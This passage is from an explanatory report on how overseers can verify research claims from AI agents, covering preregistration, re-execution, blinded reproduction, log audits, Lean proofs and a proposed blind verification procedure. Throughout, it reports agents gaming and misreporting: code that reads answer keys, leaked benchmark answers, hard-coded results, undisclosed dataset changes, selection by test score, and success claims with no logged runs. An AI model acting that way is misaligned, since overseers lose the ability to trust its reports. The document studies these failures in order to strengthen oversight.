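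So the protocol removes much of the benefit of searching, but the remaining error rate is far above 5%, partly because the threshold is low. With 100 pairs of days, coin flips would reach 53% nearly a third of the time. At the 59% that a conventional significance test requires, only two of the diary results were false, and both disappeared on the next model. That is encouraging, but two cases are too few to establish a rate.

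A determined researcher could pick the configuration that had worked best so far, or the one that had worked most often. The protocol still stopped at least 60% of false results under either strategy, and at least 50% when the researchers considered only models from one company. It detected real effects about as well as a second measurement with the same model. The typical wait for a new model was about ten days.

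Waiting for a better model without committing to a plan wouldn't have the same effect, because the researcher could search again once the model arrived. Four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false result under at least one configuration.

The overseer may not have to wait for a new model to be released. In the invented study of false answers, suppose the agent uses a second AI model to mark the 500 answers and has tuned the marking instructions. The overseer could apply the registered instructions with an existing model that the agent couldn't access. This would catch instructions that exploit one model's quirks, but not a bad scoring rule, because the new marker would apply the same rule.

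### What a registration for AI experiments should contain

To be useful, a registered plan has to cover the choices that affect the result, and experiments with language models involve many that older forms omit. Michelle Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* illustrates this with anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Vaccaro tested whether language models do the same in 2,430 versions of an experiment, varying the model, the instructions, the question, the size and presentation of the number, and the treatment of outliers. Some versions showed stronger anchoring than people typically display, some showed none, and in some the estimates moved away from the number.

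Vaccaro's template asks researchers to register:

- the exact model version, its settings and its limits on length, time and retries
- the full text of every instruction, word for word
- the history of pilot tests, including how many instructions and models the researchers tried and whether the results shaped the hypothesis
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it
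- the version and instructions of any AI model that scores the answers
- the treatment of refusals and unreadable answers
- every variation they will use to check robustness, all of which they must report
- a statement that data collection hasn't begun

Researchers may plan a study in stages, but they have to write down in advance what they will do after each possible pilot result.

Vaccaro argues that preregistration is needed exactly when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because cost no longer discourages people from trying hundreds of versions. This is a reply to some economists who have argued that preregistration has little point in such cases, since anyone can rerun the experiment. Rerunning the published version would confirm its numbers without revealing the other versions.

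The pilot history is the most valuable addition for an overseer because it addresses pre-hacking directly and the overseer can check an agent's account against the list of runs. Vaccaro argues for the template but doesn't test whether it reduces false findings. Experience with older forms suggests that its effect will depend largely on whether somebody checks the answers.

The people who evaluate agents can depart from their plans too. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a test of an autonomous research system under a registered plan. The researchers ran a pilot, saw its result and froze the system without changing it. After seeing the results of three more runs, they amended the plan to count the pilot as the first official run, so they needed one fewer run at the end. AI reviewers then assessed five papers in two formats, and the researchers saw the reviews of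 one format before choosing the other as the main result.

They disclosed both decisions and reported both sets of reviews. They also checked that the pilot had used the same files and settings as the later runs. The pilot still isn't equivalent to those runs, because they decided to keep the system unchanged after seeing the pilot's results. If the pilot had gone badly, they might have changed the system and left that run out. A reader who knows the order of events can set the pilot aside and judge the other four papers alone.

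## Checking by running: code, reproductions and formal proofs

An overseer can lock a plan or hide a test only before the work starts. Once an agent has finished, the overseer can read its report and the record of its work, run the code, or have another agent redo the analysis. Ding and colleagues rank such checks by strength, with formal proof checkers at the top, followed by tests that run code and by physical experiments. Human judgement and a model's opinion of the work are near the bottom.

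### Reading a draft and running its code

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, compares checking work by reading it with checking it by running it, on a large scale. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace for twelve weeks and wrote 936 studies with code and data. People chose the topics and provided the hardware, but weren't supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the studies trained or probed small open language models, so others could check the results by running code.

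In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal run by agents. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. In one test, referees who read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The journal's editor, also an agent, concluded that such referees cannot tell whether a paper has disclosed a weakness or hidden it.

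The referees therefore had no such objection to 5 of the broken drafts and 6 of the corrected ones. Their approval has a likelihood ratio of 6/5, or 1.2, the same as the convincing report in the earlier example. This estimate is rough because there were only 16 pairs.

A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 (49%) overturned the study's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). Major criticisms were more than twice as likely to overturn the conclusion, but an overseer who acted on every one without running it would have been wrong about half the time. Scripts can also contain mistakes, so an overseer should read a script before rejecting a study because of it.

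Reading the code also exposed problems. When an outage stopped the referee panel, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found within 15 minutes that all three made claims that didn't match their code. One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. One set of instructions gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor warned about these problems, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer significant.

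The study also compared the agents' papers with human ones, and Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous. That finding needs some caution, because the scores came from two Gemini models that read only the text, and all 21 text-only judging setups in the same study failed a sanity check that used text with its words scrambled. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from one laboratory with a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

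### Does the evidence exist?

Before running anything, an overseer can check whether the files behind a claim exist. In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Ruiying Chen (2025) tried this check on eight short tasks, such as training a small image model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agent. Without enforced checks, the agent criticised its own work and then claimed success on all eight tasks, but Chen found no logged run behind any of the claims.

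Logging was optional in that version, so some of the eight claims may have been true even though nobody could confirm them. When Chen required logging and had software check the logs after each run, two tasks failed. In one of them, the program had finished but the agent had not saved its output. The full system also checks the list of promised evidence before the run starts and rejects vague entries, such as a placeholder where the run's identifier should be. With both checks, seven tasks passed and the system blocked one before it ran.

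The paper describes the later check as having blocked both failures, yet Chen counts them as false claims that this check alone would let through. The earlier check seems mainly to have prevented wasted runs. Chen also ran each version only once, arguing that this is enough because evidence either exists or doesn't. That is true of a single run, but the same agent might save its output the next time.

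The checks add two minutes to 24 minutes of work and need no judgement. The software uses the logging service to check whether the run exists, whether it finished and whether the promised files are there. It can also check that a reported number falls within a set range, but the range can be wide. One sample contract accepts any loss (a measure of a model's error) between 0 and 5. In the invented study of false answers, this kind of check would confirm that a finished run had produced a file containing 14%, but not show how the run arrived at that figure.

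### What logs and code reveal

Agents' logs contain decisions that never reach the report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, audited two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults:

- choosing easy benchmarks
- letting test data into training
- reporting whichever measure looks best
- choosing which experiment to report by its test score

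The task was invented so that the models couldn't have seen it before. Each item is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject".

To check for leaks, they randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the answers in the test set, so that a method that didn't use those answers could score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system looked at the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracy of 97% or more in four of its 20 runs. In those runs it had cut down the dataset or made up a new one, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this.

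Both systems chose benchmarks poorly. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list, whatever they were. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group 47% of the time when it could see the best previous scores, compared with 18% when it couldn't. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system deliberately picked flattering measures, although Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first.

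Selection by test score was the clearest fault. Both systems run several candidate experiments and use an internal scoring step to pick one. The researchers swapped test scores within sets of five candidates so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that candidate before the swap, but picked it in 49% of trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the rate rose from 1% to 10%.

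The researchers then tested how well an AI auditor could detect each fault. They assembled 200 projects per fault, half with it and half without, and told the auditor what to look for. The table gives the share of faulty projects that the auditor flagged, and the share of sound ones that it flagged by mistake:

| Fault | Detected, paper only | False alarms, paper only | Detected, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
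|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, no better than chance, and 74% with the logs and code. If every false claim came with one of these faults, a clean verdict based on the paper alone would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.05 and would raise an overseer's belief in a claim from 30% to 31%. A clean verdict based on the full record would have a ratio of 3.2 and would raise that belief from 30% to 58%.

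The audit may somewhat overstate how useful the logs are. Natural cases of leaks and misused measures were rare or absent, so the researchers inserted these faults by hand and edited the logs to match. Real faults may be harder to spot in the logs. On the other hand, the auditor was an old model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer ones would probably find more faults in the same logs. Even with the full record, the auditor missed a third of the cases of selection by test score. An overseer could find these more reliably by counting the runs.

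### Running the same code again

Re-execution means running the original code on the original data to check whether it produces the reported numbers. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues at Google (2026) made re-execution part of a standard audit of their research agent's papers. The audit runs the released code to confirm each reported number, compares the written method with the code line by line, and looks up every reference. The papers passed, and all 1,814 references were real.

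Running the code catches reports whose numbers differ from its output. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each worked on problems from 15 research papers. Of their 135 submissions, 15 misreported the results of the baseline, the existing method that a new one has to beat. Three open-weight models produced 12 of those 15, though they wrote only a third of all submissions.

Agents that keep good records will nearly always pass, though, whether or not their claims are true. In the 936-agent study, the agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. Maier reports that agents then audited headline findings by recomputing them from those files, and reproduced every claim they tested. If all true claims and 95% of false ones pass a check, a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.05. A failure is much more informative because it shows that something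 in the report is wrong.

Rerunning the code also won't reveal a result that the agent typed into it, because the script will print the same number every time. Two of the submissions in *Into the Unknown* contained hard-coded results. An overseer can catch this by reading the code, or by changing the data and checking whether the result changes. In the invented study, the two models gave 170 false answers to 1,000 questions in total. If someone shuffles the saved answers between the models, both rates should come out near 17%. A script that still prints 20% and 14% isn't calculating them from the answers.

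### Reproduction without seeing the results

Reproduction means obtaining the result from the original data with newly written code. It can catch mistakes that re-execution repeats. In an earlier example, the scoring script skipped answers that exceeded a time limit, a step missing from the report. Someone who wrote a new script from the report's description would count those answers and get a different rate.

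But a reproducer who knows the published number can keep adjusting the code until it appears. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, saw this in early trials, where agents that had access to the results often copied them. Their final system keeps the results away from the agent, in four steps:

1. A language model reads the paper and writes a description of the data, samples and statistical methods, without any findings. Another copies the tables of results and blanks out every number.
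2. An agent receives the description, the blank tables and the original data, and writes a program to fill in each table. It has no access to the paper, the original code or the results.
3. Ordinary software compares every cell with the original. A number within 2% gets an A, one within 20% a B, and so on down to an E for a number with the wrong sign or an error above 60%.
4. Another agent compares the old and new code to find the cause of each mismatch.

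The researchers also scanned the files and web addresses each agent had opened, and searched the new programs for results the agent had typed in. The grading software compares only numbers, so the grade doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the paper.

They tried this on 48 papers in economics and political science that people had already confirmed as reproducible. The papers contained 222 tables with 5,149 regression coefficients, which are estimates of how strongly one quantity goes with another. The table shows results for four of the seven combinations of model and scaffold (the software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools):

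| Scaffold and model | Coefficients with the right sign | Coefficients within 2% | Coefficients off by more than 300% | Minutes per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 91% | 43% | 4% | 35 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 85% | 38% | 10% | 12 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 85% | 34% | 13% | 19 |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5.4 | 78% | 21% | 16% | 8 |

These percentages exclude coefficients that an agent failed to produce, which averaged 18% of the total. Guessing "positive" every time would give the right sign for 68% of coefficients, so the first column is less impressive than it looks. More than 80% of the best combination's estimates fell within the original 95% confidence interval. Many of the largest errors were only differences in units, such as cents instead of dollars. Three rows use the same model, and accuracy rises with time spent.

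Since people had already reproduced all 48 papers, a mismatch doesn't mean that the published number was wrong. The most common cause was a paper that described its method incompletely or incorrectly. In one case, the dataset coded Democrats as 200, the paper didn't mention this, and one agent assumed the code was 100. The agents' own mistakes were the second most common cause, and made up a smaller share of the errors for the stronger agents.

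Results also vary between attempts. When Kohler and colleagues ran two of the systems three times on 20 papers, the grades for whole tables were mostly stable, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between runs. An overseer who finds a mismatch should therefore have several fresh agents attempt the reproduction before concluding that the original is wrong. If those agents agree with each other but not with the report, the report or its description of the method probably contains an error.

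The best combination costs $7.54 per paper, so several attempts are affordable. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) mentions a human project in which 347 social scientists covered 110 papers. In that benchmark, agents received each paper with its original code and rated the paper's reproducibility on a four-point scale. The best agent was right 21.4% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. The tasks differ, but agents have clearly improved since then.

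### When the checker has read the paper

Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, took a less strict approach. For each of 180 studies, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 the whole paper, one claim from it and the data, and told it to calculate the answer instead of copying it. They ran this five times per study and got a usable estimate for 169 studies. Human analysts had also reanalysed the data for 82 of these. They measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two group means in standard deviations.

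| Agreement with the published result | Claude, 169 studies | Claude, 82 studies | Human analysts, same 82 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 80% | 95% | 83% |
| Effect within 0.05 | 24% | 40% | 28% |
| Effect within 0.20 | 50% | 65% | 66% |

Claude agreed with the published conclusion more often than the human analysts did, but it had read that conclusion, so the higher agreement doesn't show that it is the better checker. Its estimates correlated moderately with the published ones (0.46) and hardly at all with those of the human analysts (0.11). Holtdirk and colleagues caution that Claude may have stayed closer to the paper, while the human analysts were free to choose other defensible analyses.

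The researchers also tried removing the methods section, or giving the model only the abstract. In both versions, the model still received the claim it was checking. The share of effects within 0.05 stayed at 24% without the methods section and fell to 22% with only the abstract. Perhaps the methods sections contained too little detail to help, which would fit Kohler and colleagues' finding about incomplete descriptions, or perhaps the claim and the data usually suggest an obvious analysis.

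An overseer who wants an independent check should follow the stricter design. In the invented study, a new agent would receive the 1,000 saved answers, the rule for counting false ones and a table with two blank cells. It wouldn't learn that anyone expected 14%, or which set of answers came from the retrained model. The overseer can also require the original agent to describe its method completely, which a human author may no longer be able to do. If three new agents can't get the same rate from the description, the original agent has to fix the description before the overseer considers the claim any further.

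Like re-execution, reproduction can't reveal leaked test questions, because every new script works from the same saved answers.

### Correct numbers and unsupported conclusions

An agent can also get all its numbers right and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished conference submissions. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a submission.

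The agents' engineering was good. They repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code that made every result reproducible. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to reach a better conclusion. Subagents (copies that the main agent had given part of the work) misreported results five times. The main agent had instructions to double-check their reports and caught all five errors.

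The graders nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One paper was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a tabular model can handle. The agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". Rerunning the code would have confirmed every number in the paper without showing that the results didn't support such a broad conclusion.

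AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections while the agents were still working. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they could have run better experiments. This left the final papers so heavily hedged that the other grader, David Africa, found it hard to tell what the agent had done. An overseer shouldn't take a long list of limitations as a sign that the agent has dealt with them.

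Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and they had their own views on how to answer the questions. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol showed most of the same weaknesses, and the 936-agent study found similar ones. Of its 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect. In one case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors and presented them as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

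An overseer can check some of these interpretations by calculation. In the earlier example, the fall from 20% to 14% isn't statistically significant with only 200 questions, and the agent might write that the method has no effect. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point worse to 13 points better, so the data are compatible with a large improvement. An overseer could prevent this error without anyone judging the prose by allowing agents to claim "no effect" only if the interval excludes any improvement large enough to matter.

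### What a proof checker does

A program can check every step of a mathematical argument if someone writes it as a formal proof, in a language where every statement has one exact meaning. Lean is the best known of these languages. Its kernel, a small program with a fixed set of logical rules, checks that each step follows by those rules from definitions, earlier results or axioms, which are statements that mathematicians accept without proof. If any step doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof.

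A simple example is the proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice a whole number, so the two numbers are 2a and 2b, and their sum is 2(a + b). The kernel checks that this fits the definition and that the rules of arithmetic allow the rearrangement. If the author had written 2(a − b), the kernel would have rejected that step. It would also have caught the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. The author's comments for human readers do not affect the result.

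An agent can try a thousand formal proofs and submit the one that passes without weakening the evidence, whereas repeated statistical tests eventually produce a false positive. An invalid proof can pass only if the checker has a bug, and people can guard against that by using a second checker that someone else wrote.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without stopping. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

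The proof was verified without anyone having to find the argument convincing, or even follow it. Torres (2026), in *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, describes GRH Polymath, a project in which mathematicians are trying to extract a readable proof from a verified one that no one yet understands. (GRH is the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which the same work also proved.) The mathematicians already know that the theorem is true, and want an explanation for what it can teach them.

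### Checking what the theorem says

The kernel verifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is about the complex numbers, each with a real and an imaginary part, at which the zeta function equals zero. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

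Suppose someone had mistakenly limited the formal statement to zeros with a real part greater than 1. Mathematicians have long known that no such zeros exist, so the statement would be true only because it applied to nothing. The kernel would accept a short proof of it, but the hypothesis would still be open.

Smaller errors can come from the language's conventions. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, so a formula can have an unintended meaning where its denominator is zero. An author can also add axioms, in principle even the theorem itself. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, so anyone who checks the list can easily spot this.

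The person's job is still far smaller than reading the proof. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state with the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's public library, and many other people use and examine those definitions. For a newer subject, the author may have to write the definitions too, and any of them could contain a mistake. Torres reports a mismatch even in a leading company's work, between the theorem stated in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication and the version in its Lean code.

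An agent that writes both the formal statement and the proof can keep changing the statement until it can prove it, much as it can choose a favourable design before registering a study. The overseer can prevent this by writing or approving the statement before the agent starts. Suppose the agent then produces an accepted proof for 90% of true claims and, because the statement is sometimes faulty, for 1% of false ones. An accepted proof would have a likelihood ratio of 90 and raise the overseer's confidence in a claim from 30% to 97%. Almost all of the remaining doubt would be about whether the few lines of the formal statement express the claim correctly.

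Most of a research agent's claims are empirical, so a proof checker can't confirm them. For example, whether a training method cuts a model's false answers from 20% to 14% depends on what the model does when someone runs it. A formal proof could show that the scoring script follows a written rule for every possible answer, including blank and late ones, but the overseer would still need to test the model on new questions to find out how often it is wrong.

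## A verification procedure that leaves the explanation until last

A model's results on new questions are strong evidence only if the agent could not influence the questions, the scoring rule or the pass mark after learning which ones would suit it. The procedure below reaches a verdict without using the agent's argument. It is a proposal based on separate pieces of evidence, and nobody has tested the whole sequence on research agents. The closest working version is the brain-imaging system that Wei and colleagues built.

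1. The agent explores as it likes, on a computing system that logs every run.
2. It submits a bare claim with the measure, data, code and a proposed decision rule, but no supporting prose.
3. The overseer sets the measure and the threshold.
4. The overseer freezes the plan and the code.
5. Another party runs the frozen code on data the agent never held.
6. The overseer applies the rule and records the verdict.
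7. Only then does the overseer read the explanation, looking for new predictions to test.

Suppose the agent in the running example tries 20 training methods on a chat model that gives false answers 20% of the time.

### Free exploration and a bare claim

The agent can try any method, scoring rule or subset of questions while it explores. Restricting it would exclude ideas for little benefit, because a useless method has the same 5% chance of passing a sound test on new data no matter how many others the agent tried first. The agent then picks one method and submits a single sentence, such as "method 17 lowers the rate of false answers on questions of this kind, compared with the current model". It puts its motivation and proposed mechanism in a sealed file.

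Sealing the explanation prevents the overseer from accepting a false claim because it is well argued. There is fairly strong evidence that people make this mistake on short tasks, such as the ones Wen and colleagues gave their readers. The evidence that expert overseers judge better without an explanation is much weaker, since nobody has run that comparison on research reports. An agent can still persuade the overseer through its code, for example by naming a function "remove_invalid_answers" or defending a choice in a comment.

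### Setting the measure and the threshold

An agent that has finished exploring has seen which measure favours its method, so the overseer has to set the rule, though the agent can propose one. In the example, the overseer might count "I don't know" separately and require that the number of correct answers not fall. This prevents the agent from succeeding by choosing a convenient measure or reading the results leniently.

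Two experiments on AI analysts support this step. Gao and Xiao's agents agreed closely with one another when the instructions defined the measure precisely. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked Claude Code for favourable results, it changed its verdicts far more than its estimates. Both experiments tested agents directly, but each used only one dataset. An overseer can still choose a bad measure, which is a reason to have someone review the design before any results exist, as journals do with registered reports.

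The threshold rises with the number of methods the overseer tests. Suppose each retrained model answers 1,000 new questions and the old model answers another 1,000. The standard error of the difference is about 1.8 percentage points. A one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, needs a gain of 1.645 standard errors at the 5% level, or about 2.9 points. To test all 20 methods, the overseer divides the 5% by 20 and needs a gain of 2.81 standard errors, or about 5.0 points.

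| Methods tested | Gain needed (percentage points) | Chance of detecting a real gain of 6 points | Chance of detecting a real gain of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, chosen beforehand | 2.9 | 97% | 73% |
| All 20 | 5.0 | 72% | 28% |

The agent may choose the wrong method to test, but this risk can be small. Suppose one method cuts false answers from 20% to 14% and the other 19 do nothing. If each of the 20 retrained models answers 1,000 questions during exploration, the effective method will have the lowest rate of false answers more than 99% of the time. The new test will then confirm it 97% of the time, so the overall chance of success is about 96%, compared with 72% for testing all 20. The agent can't use its exploratory scores as the confirming test, because even if it compares every method with a single measurement of the old model, the best of 20 useless methods will clear the 2.9-point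 threshold about a third of the time.

These thresholds account only for luck in the choice of questions. If the random seed typically moves the retrained model's rate by two points, a useless method will gain 2.9 points or more about 14% of the time instead of 5%. The overseer can reduce this to about 7% without using more questions by training the model with five different seeds and testing each version on 200 of the 1,000 questions.

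A gain of 2.9 points is also evidence only that the method has some effect. A company that wants evidence of an improvement of at least three points would need to see a gain of about 5.9.

### Freezing the plan and logging the runs

Once the rule is final, the overseer computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the plan, the scoring script and the training code. This prevents the agent from swapping the code after approval and either side from changing the threshold after seeing the score.

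*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), a study of AI agents' memory, shows how thorough a freeze can be. For each of two experiments, the researchers packaged the hypotheses, thresholds, prompts, random seeds, exclusion rules, analysis script and a guide to interpreting the possible results. They hashed the files and deposited the package with an outside archive before the first model call. After the experiment, they locked the raw results and ran the frozen scripts once. All 1,500 scheduled sessions finished without a departure from the plan. This is good evidence that a full freeze is practical, but not that it makes findings more accurate. Anthropic's trials with frozen papers did not isolate the effect of freezing on accuracy either.

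Outsiders may also have to trust whoever holds the files. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) acknowledges that readers can't fully verify the order of events, because its plan was kept in a private repository without an independent public timestamp. This matters to a company that wants the public to believe its safety results, but not to an overseer who holds the files.

Freezing the scoring script also preserves any mistakes in it, so the overseer should first test it on cases with known answers. For *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), AI agents wrote the analysis scripts, and the researchers ran every script on positive and negative controls before using it on real results. In the example, a positive control would be two invented sets of 1,000 answers, one with 200 false answers and the other with 140. In a negative control, both sets would have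 200 false answers. The script should report a gain of six percentage points for the positive control and zero for the negative control.

The log of runs has to start on the first day, and the agent must not be able to edit it. Wei and colleagues' system counts the tests behind a claim in three ways: how many the agent declared, how many appear in its logged history and how many the code fitted. It then corrects for the largest count, so if an agent declares one test after logging forty, the system corrects for at least forty. The mathematics of the correction is reliable, but the log may be incomplete, since an agent could run a small experiment on another machine or remember results from its training data.

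In the proposed procedure, the final test needs no correction for the exploratory runs, because it uses new data. But the overseer must count how often the agent asks for a final test. If the agent submits 20 useless methods and the overseer tests each on new questions, one will pass on average at the 5% level.

### A test on data the agent never held

Another team or a separate agent now trains the model with the frozen code and scores its answers to the new questions. The team or agent does this without seeing the explanation or the exploratory scores, much like the isolated agents in Kohler and colleagues' reproductions.

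Ideally, the test data don't exist until the agent has finished its search. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes an agent that searched for better ways to combine economic forecasts. The researchers built the held-out dataset after the search ended, so the agent never had it in its working directory. But the data covered 2017 to 2025, and an agent with internet access could in principle have downloaded or reconstructed them. The paper recommends disabling internet access during the search or restricting which files the agent can open. In the running example, people could write the new questions after the agent submits its claim.

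The questions work as a held-out test only once. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) treats any held-out score that guides a revision as ordinary feedback and requires new held-out data for the revised version. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) applies the same rule to bug fixes. The researchers ran their held-out models last and read the results only after all the runs had finished. They had agreed that a model would no longer count as held out if they fixed the test software after that model had run, and they had named a replacement in case a held-out model proved unusable.

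This step has the strongest evidence. In Gunsilius and colleagues' experiments, running the agents' programs on fresh data brought the false-positive rate back to about 5%. But new data can't correct a bad scoring rule. They may also share an accidental pattern with the old data if both come from the same source, as happened with the mathematics and coding problems in Anthropic's April trial.

### The verdict, then the explanation

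The overseer accepts the claim if the model gains 3.1 points and doesn't accept it if the gain is 2.7. If the agent has a good argument that the 2.7 was bad luck, it can resubmit the claim for a test on new questions.

A strict rule rejects some true claims, and an overseer may want a looser one when less is at stake. Wei and colleagues offer three standards, and the user must choose one before seeing results. The loosest requires only that a result remain significant after correction for the number of tests and that the analysis adjust for any measured site or scanner differences. It accepted 55% of the claims that published research supported, compared with 41% under the full standard, and still accepted at most 3% of the deliberately flawed ones.

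Even when a claim meets the full standard, that falls well short of proving it. The system wrote and ran 289 analysis plans and withheld 74% of the claims. When the replication check was repeated on further data that the researchers had kept back, 37% of the accepted claims did not pass, compared with 85% of the withheld ones.

After recording the verdict, the overseer opens the sealed explanation, which can't change the verdict but may contain predictions worth testing. The mechanism in the running example, noticing weak memories, implies a larger gain on obscure facts than on famous ones. With 1,000 new questions of each kind for each model, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the gain on obscure facts would have to be about 4.2 points larger to support the mechanism at the 5% level. If the difference is smaller, the method has still passed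 its test, but the overseer has less reason to expect it to work on other models or topics.

Nobody has tested whether overseers make better decisions when they read explanations last. The argument for this order is that reading an explanation first can make overseers more likely to accept false claims, while checking a new prediction can show that the agent is wrong.

### Blind analysis in physics

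Physicists have long used a similar procedure, called blind analysis, in which they complete a measurement before they see the answer. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes an early case from the 1930s, when F. G. Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on the angle between the electron source and the detector. Dunnington asked a machinist to pick an angle of around 340 degrees, and measured it accurately only when the analysis was complete and ready to publish. Until then, Dunnington couldn't tell whether a change in the analysis brought the result closer to the expected value.

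Later experiments used software to hide the result. At KTeV, which studied the decay of particles called kaons, the software randomly kept or reversed the result's sign and added a secret constant. The physicists learned the true value only a week before announcing it. At BABAR, another particle experiment, colleagues often reviewed an analysis and asked for changes while the result was still hidden.

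Blinding can also work in a very large collaboration. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*, measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Physicists from outside the collaboration set the clock that timed the data to a secret, slightly wrong frequency. According to the *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026), the setting could lie anywhere in a range of 50 parts per million, about 400 times the uncertainty of the final result. Five analysis teams each added their own hidden offset, so they couldn't match their answers to one another's. After independent reviews, they switched to a common hidden offset and compared results. The comparison exposed minor problems in two of the seven main analyses, and the teams fixed them. They learned the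 true frequency only after freezing the whole calculation.

An overseer can use the same idea to settle a scoring rule. If some of the chat model's answers are ambiguous, the overseer could mix the two models' answers, remove the labels and let people refine the rule until they are satisfied. Without the labels, those people would find it hard to tell which model a change to the rule helps.

Physicists don't have a good estimate of how much bias blinding removes. Roodman points to measurements of particle lifetimes that agreed so closely that chance would produce such agreement only 1.5% of the time. This suggests that people stop looking for errors once a result matches earlier ones, though Roodman doesn't draw that conclusion about any single measurement. Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, considers the evidence of bias weak, noting that big historical shifts in measured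 values coincided with large improvements in accuracy, which probably came from new techniques. Golub also argues that blinding makes it harder to find systematic errors and investigate unexpected events. KTeV, for example, had to reveal the hidden sign early to finish its error analysis. Chekanov (2021), in *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics*, finds that physicists apply blinding inconsistently and often don't describe how strict it was.

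The precedent therefore shows that researchers can do demanding work while blinded, but not how many false results blinding prevents. The case for blinding may be stronger for AI agents, since they have been found in experiments to choose analyses based on the results. Golub would instead rely on the physicist's character, but that is of little use to someone overseeing an AI agent.

### A record of decisions

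A log of runs omits choices the agent makes without running anything. If the agent considers three research questions and drops two without testing them, the log will show runs only for the third.

Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (*PLOS Biology*), proposes that researchers keep a short record, during the work, of the choices AI shaped, so that other people can check them. Journals ask researchers to disclose that they used AI but not which choices it shaped, even though AI systems now help decide what to study. *TRACE* (2026), a more detailed set of principles for teams that work with AI agents, has the team keep the instruction that started each piece of work, the inputs, the important choices with their reasons, and the resulting versions. When an agent does the work, it records its choices within the session. Google DeepMind suggests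 a narrower record, a card with the prompts and outputs that produced the key insights.

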